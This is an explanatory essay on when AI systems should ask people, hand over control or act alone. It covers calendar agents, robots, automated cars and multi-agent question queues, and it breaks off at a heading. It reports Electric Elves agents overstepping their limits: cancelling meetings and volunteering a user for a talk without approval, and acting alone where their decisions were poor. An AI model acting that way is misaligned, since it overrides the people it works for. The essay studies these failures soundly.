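### How Electric Elves first failed

The Electric Elves office assistants had to weigh the delay of asking a person every day. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a research group at the University of Southern California in which each member had a software proxy called Friday. It moved meetings, ordered lunch, volunteered its user for presentations and tracked her location. The hardest thing for it to judge was whether she would reach a meeting on time. She usually had better information than Friday, but her colleagues could be left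 waiting in the meeting room while it asked her.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded a dozen features of each decision and asked the user what she would do and whether Friday should decide such cases alone in future. It used her answers to build one decision tree for choosing an action and another for choosing who decides. Whenever the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her response, which kept her colleagues waiting too. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself.

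This helped at first, but round-the-clock use led to some dramatic failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's agent generalised too far from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

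The time limit addressed the delay but did not improve Friday's ability to make the decision. When the five minutes expired, Friday had little more information than when it had determined that the user was better placed to decide.

### Passing control more than once

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of transfers and schedule changes. In their notation, *H*(5)*A* means that the human has five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. A longer strategy might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and then let the agent decide. Postponing inconveniences everyone but allows more time for a better decision.

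The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, what waiting costs, and what a postponement costs and gains. Let *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ be the values of the user's and the agent's decisions, treated here as constant. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of waiting until then. Asking the user and taking the decision back at time *T* has the expected utility

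EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) d*t*] × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers silence. Now suppose that at time *s* the agent postpones the meeting by *v* minutes at a cost of *c*. For a decision at a later time *t*, the total cost is no longer *W*(*t*) but

*W*(*s*) + [*W*(*t* − *v*) − *W*(*s* − *v*)] + *c*.

The group has already paid *W*(*s*), and from then on the costs build up as they would have *v* minutes earlier.

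An example shows why the five-minute limit did badly. Suppose the user's decision is worth 50, the agent's is worth 20, and each minute of waiting costs 1. In the Electric Elves project, users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. If an answer is equally likely in every minute, the options have these values:

| Strategy | User at her workstation | User on a handheld |
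|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, and decide after five minutes | 35.8 | 17.6 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 45 | −10 |

The five-minute limit is not the best choice in either column. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by the improvement in the decision, exceeds the loss from the delay. At the workstation, the product is 30/5 = 6 and the loss is 1, so the agent should keep waiting past five minutes. On the handheld, the product is only 30/60 = 0.5, so the agent should decide immediately.

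It makes sense for the agent to take a decision back from the user later if waiting becomes more harmful. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 10 units of value once everyone has gathered in the room. A user at her workstation should then have until the meeting starts to answer. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would let the agent keep asking while waiting does less harm. In this example the extra time is worth about 24 units, so the agent should postpone if doing so loses the group less than that. If the user were on the handheld, the extra 15 minutes would be worth nothing.

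Scerri and colleagues find that a postponement is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer. If an answer is very unlikely, the extra time is wasted, and if it is very likely, the user would have replied soon anyway. They also prove that no fixed number of postponements is always best.

### Choosing the sequence

In practice the user moves around and her chance of answering changes, so a fixed sequence was not enough for Friday. Scerri and colleagues represented the problem as a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state records details including who has control, whether the user has answered, where she is, and the time left until the meeting. In every state Friday can ask, wait, postpone, or announce that she will or won't attend.

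A policy gains reward when the user answers and when the meeting goes ahead with her present. It loses reward for keeping people waiting, moving the meeting from its original time and interrupting the user, and it loses more for a message to her phone than for a box on her screen. A fourth postponement carries an infinite penalty. A standard algorithm then computes the best action for every state in advance. Under one of the resulting policies, the system asks the user, waits if she doesn't answer, and then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

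Looking ahead in this way deals with the earlier failures. One long postponement scores better than several short ones, and it is better to ask before cancelling because a mistaken cancellation is very harmful.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. None of the serious errors recurred. Friday's typical remaining mistake was asking a few minutes too soon. Group members sent few emails about delays, but some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

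This is good evidence that the new version fixed particular faults, but weaker evidence that it saved people time, because the users included the system's own developers and there was no comparison group. The calculated utilities also depend on the model's assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a user in her office before a small meeting, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, while deciding at once scored 14.8. When the user was away from the department before a large meeting, both strategies scored 14.6, while waiting for her indefinitely scored about −2 × 10¹⁷. No meeting could matter that much, so the utilities are useful for ranking strategies but do not measure the actual harm of a delay.

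Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When the harm from delay grew slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the harm grew quickly, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance to decide before the agent took over. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate.

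Another experiment varied the penalty for moving a meeting, and Friday asked the user most often when the penalty was moderate. If the penalty is very small, a mistake does little harm and Friday can act without asking. If it is very large, Friday can safely leave the time unchanged. The user's judgment matters most between these extremes, so a system should not always ask more as the stakes rise.

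The full planning model was not always necessary. Friday agents also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, where the costs and the pattern of bids hardly varied. For these auctions, three lines of code gave the team leader a chance to choose and then let the agent decide. This simpler method closed the auctions within hours of when the full model did.

### Limits that users set themselves

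Some users wanted guarantees that did not depend on the estimated costs, so Scerri and colleagues added a constraint language that let them forbid or require particular situations and actions. Several users forbade Friday to move meetings into the lunch hour. A user could also prevent it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether she was coming. The planner rules out earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden situation as well.

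Together, the users supplied ten distinct constraints. Applying all ten eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states in one version of the model and cut planning time by 28%. No single user supplied all ten, and even the full set left many decisions open. Constraints are therefore best suited to the few things a user is sure about, with estimated costs governing the rest.

A constraint can also recreate the original problem. If a user requires Friday to ask her and forbids every other action, her colleagues are again left waiting whenever she cannot be reached. It is safer to forbid the harmful action, such as cancelling, and let Friday postpone.

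### When an override may fail

In Electric Elves, the uncertainty is whether the person will answer. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, consider a person who can try to take control without being asked, but may fail. Their framework, Flip-Team, is for systems such as remotely operated robots in which one party has control at a time, rather than systems that blend both parties' inputs. While the machine is in control, the person's attempt to override it succeeds with probability *p*. If the machine requests a transfer and the person accepts, the handoff always succeeds.

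The full model uses matrices, but the reasoning is clear with single numbers. Let *D* be the future cost that human control would save, *h* the cost to the person of switching, and *a* the cost to the machine. The person pays *h* for an attempted override even if it fails, and a handoff incurs both *h* and *a*. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the expected changes in cost are:

- waiting: 0
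- override: *h* − *pD*
- handoff: *h* + *a* − *D*

The best option is the one with the lowest figure. An override is better than waiting when *D* > *h*/*p*, and a handoff is better than waiting when *D* > *h* + *a*. A handoff is better than an override when (1 − *p*)*D* > *a*, that is, when the expected loss from a failed override is greater than the machine's switching cost. With *h* = 2 and *a* = 3, the figures are:

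| *p* | *D* | Waiting | Override | Handoff | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | −1.2 | 1 | Override |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0 | −14 | −15 | Handoff |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Waiting |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | Handoff |

An override can be the best option at some value of *D* only if *h*/*p* is smaller than *a*/(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed *h*/(*h* + *a*), or 0.4 here. Below that level, the only choice is between waiting and a handoff, and the handoff is better once *D* exceeds 5. When *p* is 0.3, the theorem in Banik and Hovakimyan's paper would start handoffs at a *D* of about 4.3, but by the paper's own cost table, waiting is still better until *D* reaches 5.

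Control passes back to the machine only if both parties agree, and the switch is worthwhile when machine control would save more than *h* + *a*. There is a range in which neither has a large enough advantage to justify a switch, and whoever has control should keep it.

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* by counting how often the person overrides the machine when she can, and alerting her if the figure is too low. But a person who rarely intervenes may be inattentive, in which case an alert would help, or she may be watching closely and finding nothing to correct, in which case it would be a nuisance.

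They tested the framework on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. No people took part. The "human" was a second control program that corrected errors quickly at high cost, and the researchers fixed *p* in advance at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 for successive phases of the flight. Over 1,000 runs, the average costs were:

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run |
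|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Flip-Team's cost was therefore 6% lower than with constant human control and 11% lower than with constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which do not match its results table.

Switching to the human whenever the error was large performed worst. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switching, but that rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches is a likelier explanation. A large current error justifies transferring control only if the new controller can improve what happens next by enough to outweigh the penalty for switching.

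### Shared aims, known costs and a safe place to wait

All these rules assume that the person and the system share the same goal. Friday maximised the benefit to the team, which was not always what its user wanted: her colleagues might want a meeting to start while she wanted to finish a call. When Scerri and colleagues weighted the colleagues' waiting time very heavily, Friday asked its user less often and acted alone even where it made poor decisions. The weights therefore determine how much say each person has, although they look like technical settings.

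The Electric Elves model also treats any answer from the user as correct. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, objected that most studies have the system accept operators' input unchecked, although operators are fallible too. For a ground robot that searches for fires, they proposed checking the operator's orders as well as the robot's plan, since an order may be physically impossible, contradict an earlier one or break a safety procedure. They had not yet tested the proposal. In the expected-utility formula, a fallible user has a lower *Q*ₕ. If tiredness reduced the value of her decision from 50 to 25, the gain from an extra minute of waiting at the workstation would be (25 − 20)/5 = 1, equal to the loss from waiting.

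The harm a decision might cause is hard to know in advance. Small changes to the weights that Electric Elves used made little difference to its behaviour, but its policy changed abruptly in other ranges, especially when the researchers varied the value of a meeting without the user. A designer should therefore check how far an estimate can be wrong before the recommended action changes. Electric Elves also planned each decision separately, even though each agent is less likely to get a prompt answer when several compete for one person's attention.

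In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) makes it a condition of good design that a system can wait for human help without serious harm. A system is in a "live state" if it can still reach its goal, perhaps with human help, and at a "dead end" if it no longer can. The Curiosity rover on Mars, for example, enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth. A rover that has run down its battery and cannot recharge it is at a dead end.

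Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system "strong" if it plans for human help and always stays safe until that help arrives, even when the person is slow or makes mistakes. He proposes that it plan first to stay in a live state and only then to reach its goal efficiently. This guarantee depends on assumptions about human behaviour, including that the person will eventually respond. It is much easier to provide for a Mars rover, which can stand still for days, than for a car on a motorway.

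### How ready drivers are to take over

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over when it issues a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between this request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

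Some drivers take much longer than average to respond. When nothing was urgent, drivers in an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The whole simulated flight in the Flip-Team test lasted three seconds, and the simulated human worked at full skill from the moment of transfer, which few real people would have managed.

Some distractions before a takeover request affect the driver's response more than others. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that earlier studies found visual tasks lengthen takeover time, while listening tasks leave it much the same as no task. This fits a simulator experiment in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), in which drivers met either a pedestrian or a stationary crash while holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. The type of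 hazard affected the takeover more than the secondary task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the crash to faster and steadier ones. This suggests that a car cannot judge readiness only from a camera pointed at the driver. However, neither secondary task required drivers to look away from the road, so the result doesn't show that reading or watching a film would be harmless.

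Drivers also differ in their ability to take over. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the most important predictor of a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. The same driver may also become less ready during a journey, since long periods of automated driving can make people sleepy, particularly on monotonous roads. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) reviews that evidence and notes that drivers who respond quickly can still control speed or steering poorly.

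In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had partial automation, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises, so many takeovers began without any request. They examined 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the automation switched off, though usually by only a fraction of a second.

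Time to collision, the measure of danger used here, is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, and the median time to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds.

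These figures show that taking control and restoring safety are separate events, but not that the drivers made matters worse. The gap was already closing, brakes take time to work, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if it had stayed on. A rule for transferring control should count the loss incurred between the driver taking control and safety being restored. In the Flip-Team example with *p* = 0.3 and *D* = 6, a handoff reduces the expected loss by 1. If the driver's first few seconds add a loss of 2, the handoff is worse than leaving the machine in control.

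The machine can be left in control only if it can still handle the situation. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The vehicles issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lanes, far too late for a driver who needs nearly three seconds just to begin taking over. A formula for choosing between person and machine would be little help by then, because neither could keep the car in its lane in the time remaining.

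Warning drivers sooner helps, up to a point. According to the figures in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time*, drivers take over 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second of warning, so they still gain 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Experimenters often give drivers seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after that long. Recommendations in the studies they reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. But if the warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

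Liang and colleagues therefore propose adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, by predicting how long the driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warnings left an average buffer of another 6 seconds. They consider the driver's gaze and physical readiness the best-tested inputs for such predictions, and measures such as heart rate promising but less reliable. Even a good prediction will sometimes underestimate how long a driver needs. A car can gain time by slowing down when it asks the driver to take over, much as Friday did by postponing a meeting, but it must also be able to stop safely by itself if the driver still doesn't respond.

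## When a system should ask, and whose question comes first

A takeover request in a car goes to one driver, who has seconds to respond. A calendar assistant's questions can usually wait longer, and in the meantime the assistant may find the answer in old messages or work on a part of the job that doesn't depend on it. But if one person oversees several such agents, their questions compete for her time.

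### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's rule compares asking with acting and with doing nothing, but it takes the worth of a question as given. The value of information, a concept that dates from work by Lindley and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s, explains where that worth comes from. An answer is valuable only if it could change what the system does:

value of the answer = expected value of the best choice with the answer − expected value of the best choice without it

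A question is worth asking when this value exceeds the cost of the interruption plus the cost of the delay.

Suppose the assistant is booking lunch with a client and doesn't know whether the client eats meat. A steakhouse is worth 100 if he does and 0 if he doesn't, and an Italian restaurant is worth 80 either way. If the assistant is 90% sure that he eats meat, its best choice without asking is the steakhouse, worth 90 on average. If it knew the answer, it could pick the better restaurant in each case, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 on average. The answer is worth the difference, 8. If interrupting the user reduces that value by 5 and each hour of waiting reduces it by 1, the assistant should ask only if it expects a reply within three hours.

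The value of the answer doesn't always rise with uncertainty. It is highest, at 16, when the assistant is 80% sure and the two restaurants are equally good bets, and it falls to 10 when the assistant is 50% sure. If a third restaurant were worth 100 to any client, the answer would be worth nothing, however unsure the assistant was. A system that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level will therefore ask some pointless questions.

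### Searching before and after asking

The client's diet may be recorded in an old email, so the assistant could look for it before bothering the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for a group of agents that share one person. Each agent has one task. To finish, it must obtain one missing piece of information and complete its independent work, the steps that don't depend on that information. In each period an agent can make one search or do one unit of work. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time.

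A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the information at all, and α the probability that a single search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ].

The numerator is the probability of *k* failures followed by a success, and the denominator is the probability of *k* failures in a row. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After one failure, the next search succeeds with probability 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21, and after two, 0.075/0.55, or about 0.14. Each search is as thorough as the first, but the probability that the email exists drops from 0.6 to 0.43 after one failure and to 0.27 after two.

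When to give up depends on four costs. Each period of delay costs *w*, which is higher for more urgent tasks, and each search costs *c*. Notifying the person of a question costs κ, and her time in answering it costs η. For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that two thresholds on the number of failed searches are enough. One determines when the agent asks. The other determines when an agent that has already asked stops searching. While the person is unavailable, it should keep searching as long as

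*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and η are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the saving is 3. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it is worth about 0.13. This is more than *c*, so the agent should make it. The sixth is worth only 0.07, so the agent should not make it.

The notification cost κ doesn't appear in this condition because the agent has already incurred it. Before the agent asks, κ strongly affects how many times it should search first. In the same example, it should ask immediately if κ is 1.5, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8. If κ is 60, it should search six times, which is more than it would with a question already open.

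### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent that still has other work might seem to have less reason to interrupt anyone. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Take a case in which *w*, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, the person is available half the time, and a single search settles whether the records contain the information, which is a 50% chance. The expected costs are:

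| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, and no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The agent should search first if it has nothing else to do, since half the time this avoids the question. If it has a unit of work left, it should ask first, because a search would displace that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent does it. For example, if the assistant still has to compare travel times to the restaurants, it should ask about the client's diet straight away and compare the times while it waits. The probability that the person has to answer is 0.5 when the agent has no other work and 0.75 when it has the extra unit.

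The last row shows why it helps if an agent can withdraw a question. If asking means giving up the search, the agent does better to hold its question back. If it can keep looking and cancel the question on finding the email, it has less reason to wait before asking. The gain here is only 0.05, and raising the cost assigned to the person's time from 1 to 1.2 per answer would eliminate it. But in the wider set of cases that Wang and colleagues examined, being able to withdraw questions always lowered the total cost, and in 19% to 40% of them it also increased the number of answers the person gave. They conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

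### Whose question the person should answer first

When several questions are waiting, no score computed from each task separately can always give the best order, as Wang and colleagues prove. This includes scores based on a question's urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere.

Their example has three agents with no other work and a person who is always available. Agent A's task is urgent (a delay cost of 4 per period), but a search would settle its question 75% of the time. Agent B's task has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance of a successful search. Agent C's has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can answer its question. The total expected costs are:

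| Open questions | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two questions, the person should answer A first because it is urgent and B can wait a period with little harm. When C joins the queue, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. Answering B first gives the system that asked A time to search, and if it succeeds, the person can turn to C immediately. Neither A nor B has changed, so a score that rates each question on its own cannot rank them correctly in both cases.

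An exact solution for the whole group quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) approximates it from problems small enough to solve exactly. It first works out the cost of each task as if that agent had a person to itself. For every pair of tasks, it then calculates how much more they cost when they share one person. Wang and colleagues call this extra cost the pairwise price of shared attention:

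Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ

Suppose two agents can only wait for a person who is available half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other question then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. PCP estimates the future cost of a situation by adding the costs of the single tasks and the extra costs of all the pairs. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, work, questions and answers with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

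The estimate is exact when no more than two pieces of information are missing. PCP therefore gives the right result in the example with A, B and C, because at most two questions remain open after one answer. If no search can succeed any more, PCP's cost is at most twice the optimum.

### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared PCP with the optimal policy and four others in 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. The singleton policy in the table compares searching with asking for each agent but does not account for the queue.

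| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case | PCP's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Never search, ask the most urgent question first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once when out of other work, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Never search, ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to three crude rules. Most of that benefit doesn't require pairwise prices, because the singleton policy is within about 1% of the optimum on average. Coordination matters more as the queue grows. In simulations, PCP's saving over the singleton policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The singleton policy searches too little when searching is resource-intensive, because it includes only the benefit to the agent that searches, although a successful search also frees the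 person to help the other agents.

In a case study, a language model (GPT-6.1 Sol) carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline the agent did not know. A search returned six documents, which included the deadline only if the search had succeeded. The rest of the documents were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the role of the person.

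PCP had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one. Its advantage over the singleton policy was largest, at 11.2%, when the person was rarely available and the cost of searching was high. The 11.2% is an average over only ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, so on its own it could easily be luck. Luck is less likely, however, because the model predicts a similar advantage of 9.4%.

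### Wrong answers and wrong estimates

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. The agents in the case study also made no mistakes, recognising all 91 successful searches and rejecting all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this result reflects how they designed the documents and doesn't test the assumption in general. A real mailbox might contain outdated information, such as a three-year-old message about a client who has since become a vegetarian.

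The search condition shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose one in ten of the records an agent finds is out of date, and acting on an outdated one loses 20. The expected loss per record found is then 2, which reduces the benefit of finding one from 3 to 1. An agent with an open question should now stop after three failed searches instead of five. If the loss from a mistake were 30, it shouldn't search at all. This assumes the person's answers are reliable. If her answers are wrong just as often, the two risks cancel out and the original threshold stands.

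PCP also requires values for *p*, α and *a*. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases. Its average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst case reached 10.3%. Underestimating the person's availability by 0.2 did the most damage, and the singleton policy then did better than PCP. An agent system could estimate availability from past replies, but a person's availability in a quiet week is a poor predictor of their availability in the week of a product launch.

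Two other simplifications affect how far the results apply. First, the model leaves out the fact that people often answer messages in batches. A user who lands after a long flight might answer eight questions in ten minutes, and their order would matter less than having them ready before she sits down. Second, the model's agents never act on a guess. In the lunch example, booking the Italian restaurant would be acceptable either way, and a real assistant should often prefer such a guess to searching or asking.

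### When in a task an answer still helps

In Wang and colleagues' model, independent work is never wasted because, by definition, it doesn't depend on the missing information. In practice, an agent may not know which of its steps need that information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents start work without a necessary detail and receive it later. They removed one detail from each of 84 tasks in tool use, simulated office work and code repair, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The agents could not ask for it.

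The clearest results come from the tool-use tasks. The figures are the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
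| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A goal is what the agent should produce, and an input is a source of data it should use. Knowing the goal early helped a lot, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. This makes sense because almost every later step depends on the goal. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input is worth supplying until about halfway. The evidence for this is weak, since the success rate was only 0.03 higher when the input was supplied at 30% or 50% than when it was never supplied. Some of the comparisons also rest on very few cases.

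They also state that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none. That fits the results for inputs clarified late, but their code-repair tests contradict it as a general rule. When the missing detail was a constraint, success was 0.81 if the agent learned of it after 10% of the task, 0.68 after 90%, and 0.56 if it never did. A programmer can often apply a forgotten rule to nearly finished code, but code written for the wrong purpose may have to be thrown away.

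In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues ran three models from late 2025 for 100 sessions each and let them ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but asking about the goal halfway through is too late to help much.

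These results favour asking about the goal before starting, even if a search might eventually reveal it. The assistant can look up a client's diet while it compares restaurants, but if the user wanted a breakfast meeting, most of the comparison is useless. However, the experiments leave out the burden on the user. Gulati and colleagues cite older research that found the timing of interruptions affects how well people do their own work, so the best time for the agent to ask may be a bad time for the user.

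### Requests from many agents at once

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Among OpenAI's staff, the median user had agents running for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. The top 1% had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. These figures don't measure how well people cope with overseeing several agents.

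The best account of the experience comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and describes human attention as the bottleneck. According to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

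Some staff can no longer read everything the agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reproduces a study's estimates of how long it would take to read one week's output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

This is a company's study of its own staff, who use its product far more than most people do. The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because an idle agent does little harm in itself. As Hochstein notes, the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the harm from waiting is serious only if the task is urgent. It would be more informative to know how many mistakes people make when they answer dozens of requests in a day, particularly if constant requests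 lead them to approve without reading.

The agents helped least with urgency. One engineer complained that they ask for help with trivial and serious matters in the same tone. Staff have responded by building tools, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

PCP can't solve this problem, because it takes the urgency of each task as given, but its tests show how much knowing the urgency helps. Two of the crude rules never search and differ only in the order of their questions. Taking the most urgent first is 31% worse than the optimum on average, and a random order is 59% worse. If every agent marks its request as urgent, the user ends up answering in an order close to random. A request is easier to rank if it includes the deadline and what the agent will do without an answer. The user can then see that one agent will book the Italian restaurant at noon, which is fine, and that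 another will let the client's contract lapse.

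## When person and system control the same action at once

Some decisions come too fast for requests and handoffs. A person guiding a robot arm with a joystick changes its direction many times a second, too often for anyone to approve each change. In blended control, the system continuously combines the person's input with its own and carries out the result, so both share authority over the same movement.

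### Mixing two commands

The usual method, called policy blending, is a weighted average:

executed input = (1 − *w*) × human input + *w* × machine input

When *w* is 0 the person has full control, and when it is 1 the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many older kinds of assistance fit this formula, from forces that push an arm away from obstacles to programs that finish a grasp once the hand is close.

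Suppose a user steers a gripper towards a cup at 10 cm per second, and her unsteady hand adds a sideways drift of 4 cm per second. If the machine aims straight at the cup at the same speed and *w* is 0.5, the gripper still moves forward at 10 cm per second, but the drift falls to 2 cm per second.

The machine can only help in this way if it has guessed the right object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore proposed that *w* should depend on the machine's confidence in its guess. One simple measure of confidence is

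*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. They call assistance timid if *w* stays low even when confidence is high, and aggressive if the machine takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

Now a bottle is 20 cm to the left of the gripper and the cup is 50 cm to the right. The user wants the cup and pushes right at 10 cm per second. The software predicts that the nearest object, the bottle, is her target and steers left at the same speed. If *D* is 50 cm and *w* equals *c*, then *w* is 0.6, and the arm moves at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 cm per second, which is to the left. As the arm nears the bottle, the software's confidence rises and the error gets worse.

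| Distance to the bottle | *w* | Arm's speed to the right | Speed she must command to hold the arm still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.4 | 2 cm/s | 6.7 cm/s |
| 25 cm | 0.5 | 0 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 0.6 | −2 cm/s | 15 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 0.8 | −6 cm/s | 40 cm/s |

A designer can cap *w* so that the person always keeps some control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8. But as the last row shows, when *w* is 0.8 the user can stop the arm only by commanding four times the machine's speed in the opposite direction, which the joystick may not allow.

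### Working out what the person wants

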